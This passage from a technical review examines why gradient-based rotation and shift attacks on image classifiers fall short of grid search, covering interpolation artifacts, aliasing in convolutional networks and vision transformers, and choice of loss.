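Yang and colleagues also found that grid search was the strongest attack. They compared it with S-PGD, their version of gradient ascent, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). All the networks had been trained with S-PGD. The table gives mean accuracies for networks trained only on the transformed images.

| Image collection | No attack | S-PGD | Grid search |
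|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% |

S-PGD achieved 7% to 11% of the grid's drop on these networks, and at most 16% with two other training methods. Engstrom and colleagues obtained higher shares, 27% to 33%, on standard networks. On their CIFAR-10 network trained with random rotations and shifts, gradient ascent achieved only 13% of the grid's drop, close to the results of Yang and colleagues.

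The S-PGD test is weaker evidence about local maxima than the test with 200 steps. Yang and colleagues specify five steps for training but give no separate number for the attack. If the attack also used five short steps, it could have missed the worst case because it couldn't move far enough, even if there were no low local maxima to stop it. The comparison still confirms that S-PGD gives a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy, even for networks trained with it.

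To check whether 775 settings are enough, they also tried a finer grid of 7,500, with 75 angles and 10 values for each shift. Across three datasets and three training methods, the finer grid lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.5 points. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 68.14% to 65.69%. The usual grid therefore misses some errors, and gradient ascent falls short of the worst case by slightly more than the tables show. For the standard CIFAR-10 network in the first table, a perfect search could lower accuracy by at most another 2.80 points.

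Random search remains competitive when the attack has one more parameter. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes in size of up to 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 74% on unaltered images to 49% under random search, and to 46% under both grid search and GeoRobust, the paper's own method. GeoRobust uses no gradients. It repeatedly divides the set of allowed transforms and searches the promising parts more closely.

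Wang and colleagues then applied GeoRobust to 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The search lowered the accuracy of the transformer Swin from 80.20% to 34.60%. The most robust model, a large version of the transformer BEiT, still fell from 85.60% to 65.60%. Newer architectures thus have many harmful settings too. The study did not include a gradient attack, so it offers no evidence on whether gradient ascent would find those settings more easily in these models than in older networks.

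Some searches without gradients perform poorly. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* tested an evolution strategy on MNIST, which randomly picks a new setting near the worst one found so far and moves there if the new setting is worse for the network. After ten iterations, the network still classified 37.61% of the images correctly, compared with 27.19% under worst-of-10 and 0.00% under grid search. Running the strategy for a hundred iterations did not strengthen the attack, and accuracy was 37.87%.

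The evolution strategy uses no derivatives, so bad derivatives can't be the cause of its poor result. Like gradient ascent, it bases later tries on the best point so far, whereas random guesses cover the whole allowed set independently. The paper offers another explanation, that harmful settings often lie near the limits of the allowed set, where the strategy rarely samples. The result comes from a small project that used one collection and a different network from Engstrom and colleagues, so it is only weak evidence that local search itself is part of the problem.

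### A runway detector under roll and contrast changes

Theau and Ducoffe made the same kind of comparison in August 2026 for their aircraft landing system, first varying only the roll angle and then varying the contrast as well. A position error above 1,000 meters counts as a failure, and the survival rate is the share of images without a failure.

The gradient attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size during the search. APGD is part of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing robustness to pixel changes. The experiment compared APGD with random search and GeoRobust on 100 images, with roll limits from 2° to 30°.

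With roll as the only parameter, APGD did no better than random search, and GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate at every roll limit. When Theau and Ducoffe added contrast, APGD did worse than random search, while GeoRobust brought the survival rate close to zero at the widest limits. APGD's adaptive step size therefore did not make gradient ascent competitive, even with only one or two parameters.

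Giving APGD more computing time did not solve the problem either. In a test with roll of up to 10° and contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.4, each attack had between 0.1 and 5 seconds per image. The median error leveled off at around 500 meters under APGD but passed 1,000 meters within two seconds under GeoRobust.

The estimate of how much roll the system can tolerate depended strongly on the attack. Theau and Ducoffe looked for the roll limit at which the survival rate fell below 10%. With GeoRobust, this limit was around 15° for images taken less than 2,600 meters from the runway and around 30° for medium and long distances. With APGD, the survival rate at most distances had still not fallen below 10% at 45°, the end of the tested range. In those cases, a tester who relied on APGD would have overestimated the tolerable roll by at least half.

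Theau and Ducoffe filled the empty corners by reflection, so a black border can't explain APGD's failure in this study. This partly resolves what the earlier padding experiments left open, although the task and the network are different.

Another possible cause is the differentiable solver that replaced the usual one for the gradient attack, since a poor replacement could give APGD a misleading gradient. Theau and Ducoffe compared the two solvers. With the true corner positions, the median error was 69.6 meters for the usual solver and 69.9 meters for the differentiable solver. With corners predicted by the network, the medians were 201.3 and 238.0 meters. They conclude that the failure comes from the uneven loss surface, not the solver.

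This control does not fully support that conclusion. It compares the solvers' outputs, but the attack depends on their derivatives, and two functions can have similar values but different slopes. The medians are also close only because they don't reflect large outliers. With predicted corners, the replacement's median error was 6.8% of the distance, but its mean error was 58.6%. An attack searches for settings with large errors, and the replacement may be least reliable at those settings.

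Missed runways also hinder gradient ascent. When the network detects no runway or fewer than four corners, the solver can't compute a position, and Theau and Ducoffe set the error to 5,000 meters. The error jumps to this value and then stays constant, with a derivative of zero, so APGD has no gradient to guide it to such a setting. Random search and GeoRobust can reach one directly. Some of APGD's shortfall may therefore come from these jumps and not from low local maxima.

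## How interpolation creates false maxima

The loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted have many low peaks, but the plots don't show what causes them. One possible cause is the bilinear sampler, whose blur changes with θ. If the classifier's loss reacts to this blur, resampling on the pixel grid adds bumps to the loss surface that the rotation or shift alone would not cause, and a peak that exists only because of these bumps is a false maximum.

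### Blur and the fractional shift

When a picture moves by a whole number of pixels, the sampler copies every value unchanged. When a fraction a of a pixel is left over, each new value mixes two neighbors:

$$y_n = (1-a)\,x_n + a\,x_{n+1}.$$

In a row that alternates between 0 and 100, a quarter-pixel shift leaves values of 25 and 75, and a half-pixel shift turns every value into 50. The stripes come back as the shift continues, and after a full pixel they are as sharp as before.

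A real image contains patterns of many widths, which Fourier analysis separates into waves. The frequency ω of a wave is the angle it advances per pixel. Stripes that repeat every two pixels have ω = π, the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, and stripes that repeat every four pixels have ω = π/2. Linear interpolation multiplies each wave by 1 − a + ae^{iω}. The squared size of this factor is the share of the wave's power that remains:

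$$P(a,\omega) = (1-a)^2 + a^2 + 2a(1-a)\cos\omega = 1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\cos\omega).$$

At a = 0, every wave keeps all its power. At half a pixel, stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 85% of their power, those that repeat every four pixels keep 50%, and those that repeat every two pixels keep none.

Adding up all the waves shows that, in a row whose ends wrap around, interpolation lowers the sum of the squared pixel values by a(1 − a) times the sum of the squared differences between neighbors. A picture with many sharp edges therefore changes more than a smooth one.

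The blur follows the factor 2a(1 − a), which rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 within each pixel. Its slope is −2 just before a whole-pixel shift and +2 just after, so the blur has a kink at every whole pixel. This kink comes from the slope jumps in the sampler, which can have either sign in single pixel values and partly cancel there, but all have the same sign in the total power and add up.

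### A model of a false maximum

The following model is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that the loss rises steadily by g per pixel of shift and that blur adds a term of strength c. Within one pixel, the loss is then

$$L(a) = g\,a + c\cdot 2a(1-a), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

Its slope is g + 2c(1 − 2a), which reaches zero at

$$a^{*} = \frac12 + \frac{g}{4c}.$$

When |g| < 2c, this point lies between the two whole-pixel positions, and gradient ascent stops there even though the loss would be higher a few pixels further on.

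With g = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the ascent stops at a = 0.625, where the loss is 0.156. The loss falls to 0.100 at the next whole pixel, so the attack would have to cross a dip of 0.056 to reach the next peak, which is 0.1 higher than this one. If g were above 0.4, the trend would outweigh the blur at every point and the ascent would continue past the whole pixel.

Shifts from −3 to 3 pixels contain six such intervals, so a search along one axis can encounter up to six false maxima. If the loss is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical term of this form, the plane of shifts contains up to 36. With the ImageNet limits of 24 pixels, there are up to 48 false maxima per axis and 2,304 in the plane. In the numerical example, the six peaks along one axis range from −0.144 to 0.356, and only searches that start in the last interval reach the highest one.

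A fixed step of 0.03 pixels, one hundredth of the CIFAR-10 limit, is too small to jump out of such an interval. On ImageNet, the same rule gives a step of 0.24 pixels, and the ascent in this example still oscillates around the peak. If the rule refers to the full range instead of the limit, the step doubles to 0.48 pixels and some runs would jump over the dip.

Blur can also lower the loss, for example when it removes a texture that misleads the network. The constant c is then negative, and the false maxima move to the kinks at whole-pixel positions. Each of these positions is a sharp peak as long as |g| < 2|c|. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in either direction, there are seven peaks per axis and 49 in the plane.

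### Rotation spreads the blur

A rotation moves each pixel by a different distance, so no single fraction a applies to the whole image. A corner pixel moves half a pixel at about 1.3° in an image 32 pixels wide and at about 0.18° in one 224 pixels wide. A pixel 5 pixels from the center moves that far at 5.7°. Some parts of the image are therefore at their blurriest while others are sharp again, and the effects of the blur partly average out.

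For small angles, rotation slides each row sideways in proportion to its distance from the center, so the fractional part of the shift, a, varies from row to row. The average of 2a(1 − a) over all fractions is 1/3, compared with a maximum of 1/2 for a pure shift. In a 32-pixel image, the average over the rows first reaches 1/3 at about 1.8°, when the outermost rows have moved half a pixel, and stays between roughly 0.31 and 0.38 at larger angles. A 224-pixel image reaches 1/3 at about 0.26°.

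Interpolation adds no blur when the rotation angle is 0° and any shift is by whole pixels. A small rotation in either direction adds blur in proportion to the angle. The loss surface can therefore have a sharp dip at 0° if blur raises the loss, or a sharp peak if blur lowers it.

Rotation also weakens the false maxima along the shift axes. Rotating a 32-pixel image by about 1.8° moves its top and bottom rows a full pixel relative to each other. The rows' offsets then cover all fractions of a pixel, and a further shift only changes which row has which fraction. At 10°, the average blur varies with the shift at most about 6% as much as at 0°. The 36 false maxima in the model therefore occur at angles near zero, and only about one in 16 random starts between −30° and 30° falls within 1.8° of zero.

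This calculation counts all rows equally, but a network's answer may depend mostly on a small part of the image. In a region 10 pixels high, the fractions cover a full pixel only when the angle reaches nearly 6°, so the false maxima could persist over a wider range of angles.

### Moving edges

Yang and colleagues note that rotation creates edge artifacts in addition to interpolation. With black filling, as the picture shifts to the right, the first column of output pixels fades to black over one pixel of shift, and then the second column starts to fade. If the network reacts more strongly to one column than to the next, the slope of the loss jumps when the fading moves between them. These jumps occur at whole-pixel shifts, like the kinks in the blur.

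Under rotation, the border crosses the pixel grid at an angle, so its pixels fade at different times and the jumps are smaller and more frequent. Mirror padding avoids the black border but leaves a crease where the picture reverses direction. Cropping can also change the loss, and better interpolation can't remove that effect because it doesn't depend on the kernel (the sampler's weighting function).

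### The same pattern in image registration

Researchers in medical imaging and remote sensing measured these artifacts in image registration long before anyone attacked classifiers with rotations. Registration aligns two pictures of the same thing, such as two brain scans. A program searches for the shift and rotation of one picture that give the highest similarity score, resampling the picture for each candidate. A parametric attack runs the same kind of search but maximizes the classifier's loss instead of a similarity score.

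A common score is mutual information, which measures how well the gray values of one image predict those of the other. Pluim, Maintz and Viergever (1999), in *Mutual information matching and interpolation artifacts*, found sudden changes in this score at shifts that line up the two pixel grids. These positions need no interpolation, so the interpolation error disappears there and returns on either side. They showed the resulting artifacts on clinical images and reported that the patterns of local extrema hinder the search.

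A follow-up, *Interpolation artefacts in mutual information-based image registration* (2000), tested the role of the grids by slightly resampling one of the images so that the two grids had different spacings. This could make the score drastically smoother, which is good evidence that the grids cause the artifacts, because the scene and the scoring method stayed the same.

In *Analysis of Artifacts in Sub-Pixel Remote Sensing Image Registration*, Inglada, Muron and colleagues compared an optical and a radar satellite image of an area near Bucharest, estimating a local shift for many small windows. When they interpolated the radar image, many of the estimated shifts were multiples of half a pixel, which the landscape could not explain. When they interpolated the optical image instead, the shifts were spread more evenly.

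They attribute the difference to noise. Interpolation blurs the image, and blur suppresses noise, so a noisy image matches its partner better at half-pixel shifts. To check this, they compared a satellite image with a noisy copy of itself, for which the correct shift is zero. With linear interpolation, the correlation had strong false maxima close to half a pixel on either side. The match also gets worse as the images move apart, which kept these maxima from falling exactly at half a pixel. The model above also combines a trend with a blur term, and the trend moves its peak away from 1/2 in the same way. With mutual information, the false maxima were at about a third of a pixel. The half-pixel peaks in the estimated shifts also disappeared when they smoothed the image before the search.

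*Interpolation artifacts in sub-pixel image registration* (2009) traces the problem to the energy of the interpolated image, which is the sum of its squared pixel values. Some widely used interpolation methods give this energy several local optima. These optima can carry over to three common registration scores, including mutual information, unless other terms in the score outweigh them. The condition |g| < 2c expresses the same balance for the model case.

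The artifacts are weaker for rotation, which agrees with the averaging described above. *Automatic PET-CT Image Registration Method Based on Mutual Information and Genetic Algorithms*, citing earlier work, states that they are most evident for translation and therefore tests for them only under translation.

Some local maxima in image registration have nothing to do with interpolation. *Mutual information based registration of medical images* (Pluim, Maintz and Viergever, 2003) distinguishes peaks where two images match well locally from peaks that the implementation creates through interpolation or changes in the overlapping area. The peaks on a classifier's loss surface need to be separated in the same way. Registration results can't be used to set the value of c for a classifier, because blur tends to improve the match between noisy images but can raise or lower a classifier's loss, depending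 on the image and the network.

### Four ways to interpolate

The amount of blur depends on the kernel. Nearest-neighbor interpolation uses one pixel, bilinear four and bicubic 16. Some of the bicubic weights are negative, which preserves more contrast. Fourier interpolation shifts every wave in the image by exactly the right amount, which is equivalent to using a sinc kernel.

The table shows how much of their power stripes keep after a half-pixel shift. The bicubic figures use a common version of the kernel, whose weights at that shift are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16.

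| Kernel | 8-pixel stripes | 4-pixel stripes | 3-pixel stripes | Behavior as the shift changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 100% | 100% | 100% | the picture jumps a full pixel at a time |
| Bilinear | 85% | 50% | 25% | blur with a kink at each whole pixel |
| Bicubic | 98% | 78% | 47% | weaker blur without a kink |
| Fourier | 100% | 100% | 100% | no change in blur |

Nearest-neighbor interpolation adds no blur, but its output changes in jumps, so the attack gets a gradient of zero. Bicubic interpolation weakens the false maxima but doesn't rule them out, because its blur still rises and falls once per pixel. If blur lowers the loss, the peaks at whole-pixel shifts become rounded instead of sharp.

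Fourier interpolation removes the variation for shifts, but it treats the image as if its opposite edges joined, which produces ripples where those edges differ in brightness. Fourier interpolation also doesn't solve the problem for rotation. A square pixel grid can hold detail √2 times finer along its diagonals than along its rows. A rotation can turn this diagonal detail toward the rows, where the grid can't represent it, so it shows up as false coarser patterns unless the program filters it out first.

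A kernel that blurs more can still produce fewer false maxima. Inglada and colleagues tested a cubic B-spline kernel, which blurs even at whole-pixel shifts. By their formula, stripes that repeat every four pixels keep 44% of their power at a whole-pixel shift and 42% at a half-pixel shift. With bilinear interpolation, the power kept drops from 100% to 50%. The B-spline kernel produced much weaker false maxima because its blur hardly changes with the shift.

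The sinc function cut off after four pixels also produced strong false maxima, like those of linear interpolation. At a shift of half a pixel, its four weights add up to only 0.85, so the whole picture darkens. With ten pixels, the false maxima almost disappeared. *Evaluation of Interpolation Effects on Upsampling and Accuracy* compared seven interpolation methods for medical image registration and found that the choice of kernel significantly affected accuracy, while the choice among four similarity scores did not. A windowed sinc kernel, which tapers off gradually, did better than a cubic B-spline.

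### How strong the case against interpolation is

The evidence that interpolation creates false maxima is strong in image registration, where researchers changed the interpolation kernel or the grid and the artifacts changed too. The same claim about attacks on classifiers is mostly an inference. Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation throughout and did not isolate its effect, and no published experiment appears to have rerun a gradient attack over rotations and shifts with a different kernel.

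Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, come closest to testing whether interpolation traps gradient ascent. They measured robustness to rotation with nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, but their main tests try every whole degree instead of following a gradient. Their method turns each image to a standard orientation before classification, so the network would receive the same picture from an ideal continuous image whatever its original angle. On CIFAR-10, a standard network trained and tested with this method classified 87.99% of upright images correctly, but only 68.60% at each image's worst angle. Gandikota and colleagues name interpolation artifacts as one reason why the standard orientation is unstable on real images. This suggests that resampling can contribute to wrong labels, but the experiment doesn't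 show whether it traps gradient ascent.

Switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation does not make the interpolation error negligible. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) must bound this error to prove that a label stays the same under rotation. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, it could prove this for 91 of 100 images with bilinear interpolation and for 90 with bicubic. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the bicubic errors were too large for the method.

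Two studies compared interpolation kernels in attacks that change individual pixels. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines attacks that compute pixel changes on one network, randomly resizing the image before each gradient, and then test those changes on another network. When the first network had been trained to resist attacks, resizing lowered the success rate by 10.4 percentage points with bilinear interpolation and by 5.1 with bicubic. For ordinary networks, the kernel made a difference of less than 2 points. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) found no effect of the kernel on the success rate. Neither study searched over transformation parameters, so they provide little evidence about false maxima.

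 Still, *The Scissors Effect* offers a useful parallel, since it concludes that the kernel changes the size of the harm but not its direction.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the bilinear sampler in a gradient search over transformation parameters, to align images rather than to attack a model. Their sampler returns the same pixel values as bilinear interpolation but different gradients, and it let the search succeed from a wider range of starting points. This improvement shows that poor gradients can mislead a search. However, the new sampler does not remove the blur from interpolation or any false maxima that the blur creates in the loss.

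Some evidence points away from interpolation. The ImageNet grid of Engstrom and colleagues contains only whole-pixel shifts (−24, −12, 0, 12 and 24). If the software places these shifts exactly on source pixels, a search over shifts alone involves no interpolation, so blur can't explain the errors it finds. On the black canvas, where no part of the picture leaves the frame, such a search still lowered accuracy from 73.60% to 28.03%. The network's prediction therefore changes with position even when every pixel value stays the same, although these results don't show how many local maxima lie between the tested shifts.

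Removing the blur from fractional shifts doesn't make ordinary networks stable. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) reports that fractional shifts degrade even networks that are invariant to whole-pixel shifts. It proves that the paper's own network withstands fractional shifts, but only with the ideal sinc kernel and an image that wraps around at its edges. The proof also requires changes inside the network to prevent aliasing, so a better kernel alone doesn't provide this guarantee.

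A direct test would run gradient ascent on the same network and images from the same starting points with bilinear, bicubic and Fourier interpolation, and record where each run stops. It would also repeat the grid search with each kernel, because the worst case may change too. The steps would have to be much smaller than a pixel, and the images would need a wide margin to limit the border's influence. If interpolation is the cause, the bilinear runs at angles near 0° should cluster at particular fractions of a pixel, as the estimated shifts did in the satellite images. With Fourier interpolation, the clusters should disappear and gradient ascent should come closer to the result of the grid search.

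A simpler check avoids interpolation by computing the loss only at whole-pixel shifts, such as the 49 positions within 3 pixels in each direction. If some of these positions have a higher loss than all their neighbors, those maxima must come from the network or the edges of the picture, not from blur.

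## What the network adds to the unevenness of the loss

The loss would be uneven even if resampling were perfect, because the network does its own sampling. Most image classifiers shrink the picture as they process it, and many of their layers keep only every second value. Which values they keep depends on where the object lies on the pixel grid, so a small shift can change the answer.

### Keeping every second value

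A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so when the picture moves by one pixel, the layer's output, called a feature map, moves by one pixel too. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions, and apart from edge effects this average doesn't depend on where the object is. But if a layer has a stride of 2, meaning it moves its filter two pixels at a time, the average can change when the picture moves by one pixel. Max-pooling, which replaces each small window with its largest value, usually has a stride of 2.

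Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with a row of eight pixels and windows of two.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Max-pool with stride 2 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average of the result | 0.5 | 1 |

The shift is a whole pixel, so it needs no interpolation, yet the average doubles. Fourier interpolation, which adds no blur, shows what happens in between. After a shift of a pixels, the average of the pooled row is

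$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\sin(\pi a/2)\big|.$$

The average peaks at every odd shift and returns to 0.5 at every even one. If the loss rises with this average, gradient ascent stops at the nearest odd shift. There are four such peaks from −3 to 3 pixels. They are equally high here, but in a real network other features also respond to the shift and can make some peaks much lower than others.

Each further layer with stride 2 doubles the distance after which the pattern repeats. Zhang measured this in VGG, a convolutional network with five pooling layers, where only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, are certain to leave the final features unchanged. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives a subsampling factor of 60 for the larger network InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance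 holds for only one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

The underlying effect is aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid reappears as a false coarser pattern. For example, stripes that repeat every three pixels look like stripes that repeat every six once a layer drops every second value. Azulay and Weiss prove that a stride does no harm if the feature map contains no detail too fine for the coarser grid. The network could then reconstruct the dropped values from the remaining ones, and the average over the remaining values equals the average over all of them.

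They illustrate the problem with a unit that detects a part of an object and responds only when the part is exactly at its center. With a stride of 2, the feature map registers the part on even pixels and misses it on odd ones. A unit with a broader response would still register it from the neighboring position. The same reasoning applies to a small rotation, which shifts each part of the picture slightly differently. As the angle grows, some detectors stop registering their parts while others start, so the loss can rise and fall several times.

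### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. In one test they scaled each image down to about 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black 224-pixel canvas and moved it by one pixel. They used the same shift for every image and did not choose it to cause errors. The original and shifted inputs contain exactly the same picture, so neither blur nor cropping can explain a difference in the output. One version of ResNet-50 changed its predicted label for 20% of the images, and another did so for 29%. For the first version, the probability of the top class changed by 0.086 on average.

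Networks were more stable on images that resembled their training data. When Azulay and Weiss cropped the images as in ordinary training and then shifted the crop by one pixel, the same two versions of ResNet-50 changed their labels for only 6% and 14% of images. Sensitivity was close to zero for images with very similar neighbors in the training set and approached 30% for the least typical ones. An image rotated by 25° with black corners is unusual in ImageNet, so a parametric attack probably searches where the network is least stable.

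Two further experiments connect the instability to the strides. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of the networks. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones. They also trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes not used in training. This is the clearest evidence that subsampling causes the problem, but removing it from a network for large images would take far too much computation.

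### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result, and adds a blur between them. With the weights 1, 2, 1 (divided by 4), the original row in the example becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row becomes 0.75 everywhere, so both now average 0.75.

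On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an image. For ResNet-50, a five-pixel blur raised this consistency from 89.20% to 91.31% and accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%. Consistency rose more for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, from 88.1% to 98.1% with a seven-pixel blur. In short clips of a slowly rotating image, the blur also reduced how often the label changed between consecutive frames, from 6.79% to 5.67%.

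The modest gain on ImageNet agrees with Azulay and Weiss's tests of Zhang's networks, in which shifting a small picture in a black frame by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear operations between the filters, which create new fine detail after the blur. Suppose a single bright pixel, after blurring and subsampling, gives the values 0, 4, 4, 0 at one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 at the next. Both rows add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies the common ReLU operation, which sets negative values to zero, the first row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0.

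Michaeli and colleagues therefore changed the nonlinear operations too. Their alias-free network modifies ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Before each subsampling step, it removes every frequency the coarser grid can't hold. It also replaces the usual nonlinearity with a quadratic polynomial. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, so the network can temporarily switch to a finer grid to compute the square, then remove the excess detail. The kink in a ReLU, by contrast, creates arbitrarily fine detail, which no finite grid can hold.

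The comparison included adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), an earlier method in which the network's choice of which values to keep moves with the image. The table gives ImageNet accuracy when an exhaustive search picks the worst shift for each image.

| Network | No shift | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 76.63% | 73.65% |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.11% | 82.11% | 79.68% |
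| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% |

These shifts wrap around at the image edges, and the half-pixel ones use ideal interpolation. Whole-pixel shifts don't affect the APS network, so its loss of 2.43 points comes entirely from positions between pixels. Ideal interpolation doesn't blur the image, so the loss comes from the network's own response to the fractional part of a shift. Under bilinear shifts of up to 8 pixels on a black background, where the guarantee no longer applies, the alias-free network still beat the other two by more than 4% on the finest grid.

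Gaining this robustness lowered accuracy on unshifted images by 1.08 points, mostly because of a change to the normalization layers, and increased training time from 84 hours to 418.

An alias-free network removes both the low and the high peaks in the loss. If the loss is the same at every shift, neither gradient ascent nor a grid search can find a worse one. The experiments by Zhang and by Michaeli and colleagues show that aliasing contributes to the unevenness, but they do not show that gradient ascent would find the worst case in a network with less aliasing. They used random shifts or tried every position on a grid, and neither method counts the peaks where gradient ascent would stop.

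### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this step is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. A one-pixel shift therefore changes the contents of every patch, and only a shift by a full patch moves the contents intact. Most transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so even a full-patch shift can change the output.

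Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free transformer starts from XCiT, whose attention compares feature channels across the whole image instead of comparing patches with each other. When the image shifts, even by a fraction of a pixel, the output of this attention shifts with it. Michaeli and Soudry replaced the single step that divides the image into patches with several smaller reductions, each with a filter, and removed the position codes. In the smallest version, the share of images that kept their label after a random half-pixel shift rose from 82.0% to 98.7%. Accuracy at the worst half-pixel position within 3 pixels rose from 52.9% to 69.5%, while accuracy on unshifted images hardly changed. Training a larger version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

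The comparison also included more realistic shifts that don't wrap around. When the crop moved by up to 6 whole pixels, an ordinary vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other model tested. But under bilinear shifts of at most one pixel, it did better than the standard XCiT and two other designs that borrow ideas from convolutional networks. The kind of unevenness therefore varies among newer architectures, and the size of the shift matters.

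Two papers from June 2026 address other parts of the problem. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies the patch grid as a separate source of aliasing. It runs the trained model, unchanged, with several offsets of the patch grid, then realigns the predictions and averages them. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) argues that position codes make exact rotational symmetry hard to achieve in a transformer. It instead examines whether a small rotation changes the codes only slightly, a property that a gradient attack would also need.

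### Flat regions and the choice of loss

Low peaks are one obstacle, and the flat regions that Engstrom and colleagues saw on MNIST are another. The usual loss can produce them whenever the network is very confident. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes, let m be the correct class's logit minus the other one. The cross-entropy loss and its derivative are then

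$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

At m = 2, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.88, and the factor in front is 0.12. At m = 10, the probability is 0.99995 and the factor is 0.000045. Even if the logits change equally fast with the angle in both cases, the loss gradient is about 2,600 times smaller in the second.

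If m falls by 0.1 per degree of rotation, an attack that multiplies the raw derivative by 0.3 turns the image by about 0.7° in 200 steps starting from m = 2, but by less than a thousandth of a degree starting from m = 10. Using sign steps or dividing the gradient by its length before each step avoids this slowdown.

Even a sign-based attack can be left without a direction, because the cross-entropy gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, describes this problem and proposes a loss that doesn't change when all logits are scaled by the same factor.

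A simpler alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. Its slope doesn't shrink as confidence grows. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the same contrast for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, where the cross-entropy gradient fades once that label is far ahead. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) also recommends taking the gradient from the logits when overconfident predictions make an attack fail. In its test on networks with random weights, a logit-based loss strengthened the attack on one type of model but not on a Bayesian one.

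The margin loss is also positive exactly when the label is wrong. In the earlier example where cross-entropy was higher for a correct label than for an error, the margin loss is −0.29 for the correct label and 0.20 for the error.

A drawback is that the gradient jumps when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. *MMA Training* (2018) found that this made training unstable and used a smoothed version of the loss. The jumps are less serious for gradient ascent because the loss is always the larger of two values, so a switch between classes can create a valley or a bend but no new peak.

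Changing the loss doesn't remove existing peaks. With two classes, cross-entropy always rises when the margin loss rises, so both have their maxima at the same settings. A sign-based attack also takes the same steps with either loss unless the gradient rounds to zero. A margin loss can therefore get an attack moving again when it has stalled on a plateau, but not when it has stopped on a low peak caused by aliasing or blur.

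### A network trained against pixel attacks

If the network contributes to the unevenness, a smoother network should give more useful gradients. One result from Engstrom and colleagues fits this idea. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ pixel attacks, which limit how much each pixel can change. The table compares its accuracy with the standard network's.

| Attack | Standard network | ℓ∞-trained network |
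|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| One random setting | 60.93% | 58.33% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| Grid search | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On the standard network, gradient ascent lowers accuracy no more than a random setting does. On the ℓ∞-trained network, it lowers accuracy by 25 points more than a random setting, which is almost half of the gap in accuracy between a random setting and the grid.

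The improvement plausibly occurs because ℓ∞ training discourages sharp rises in the loss over distances of about one attack step. One step shifts the image horizontally by 0.03 pixels, which changes a pixel by at most 7.7 brightness levels, and ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 typically allows changes of up to 8. But the training has this effect only near the training images, not across the whole allowed set of rotations and shifts.

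Lower confidence could also explain the result. The ℓ∞-trained network makes more mistakes on unaltered images and is probably less sure of its answers, so its loss gradients may be larger. If the attack used raw derivatives, larger gradients alone would let it move farther, even on a loss surface with just as many peaks. Repeating the attack with sign steps on both networks would help separate the two explanations.

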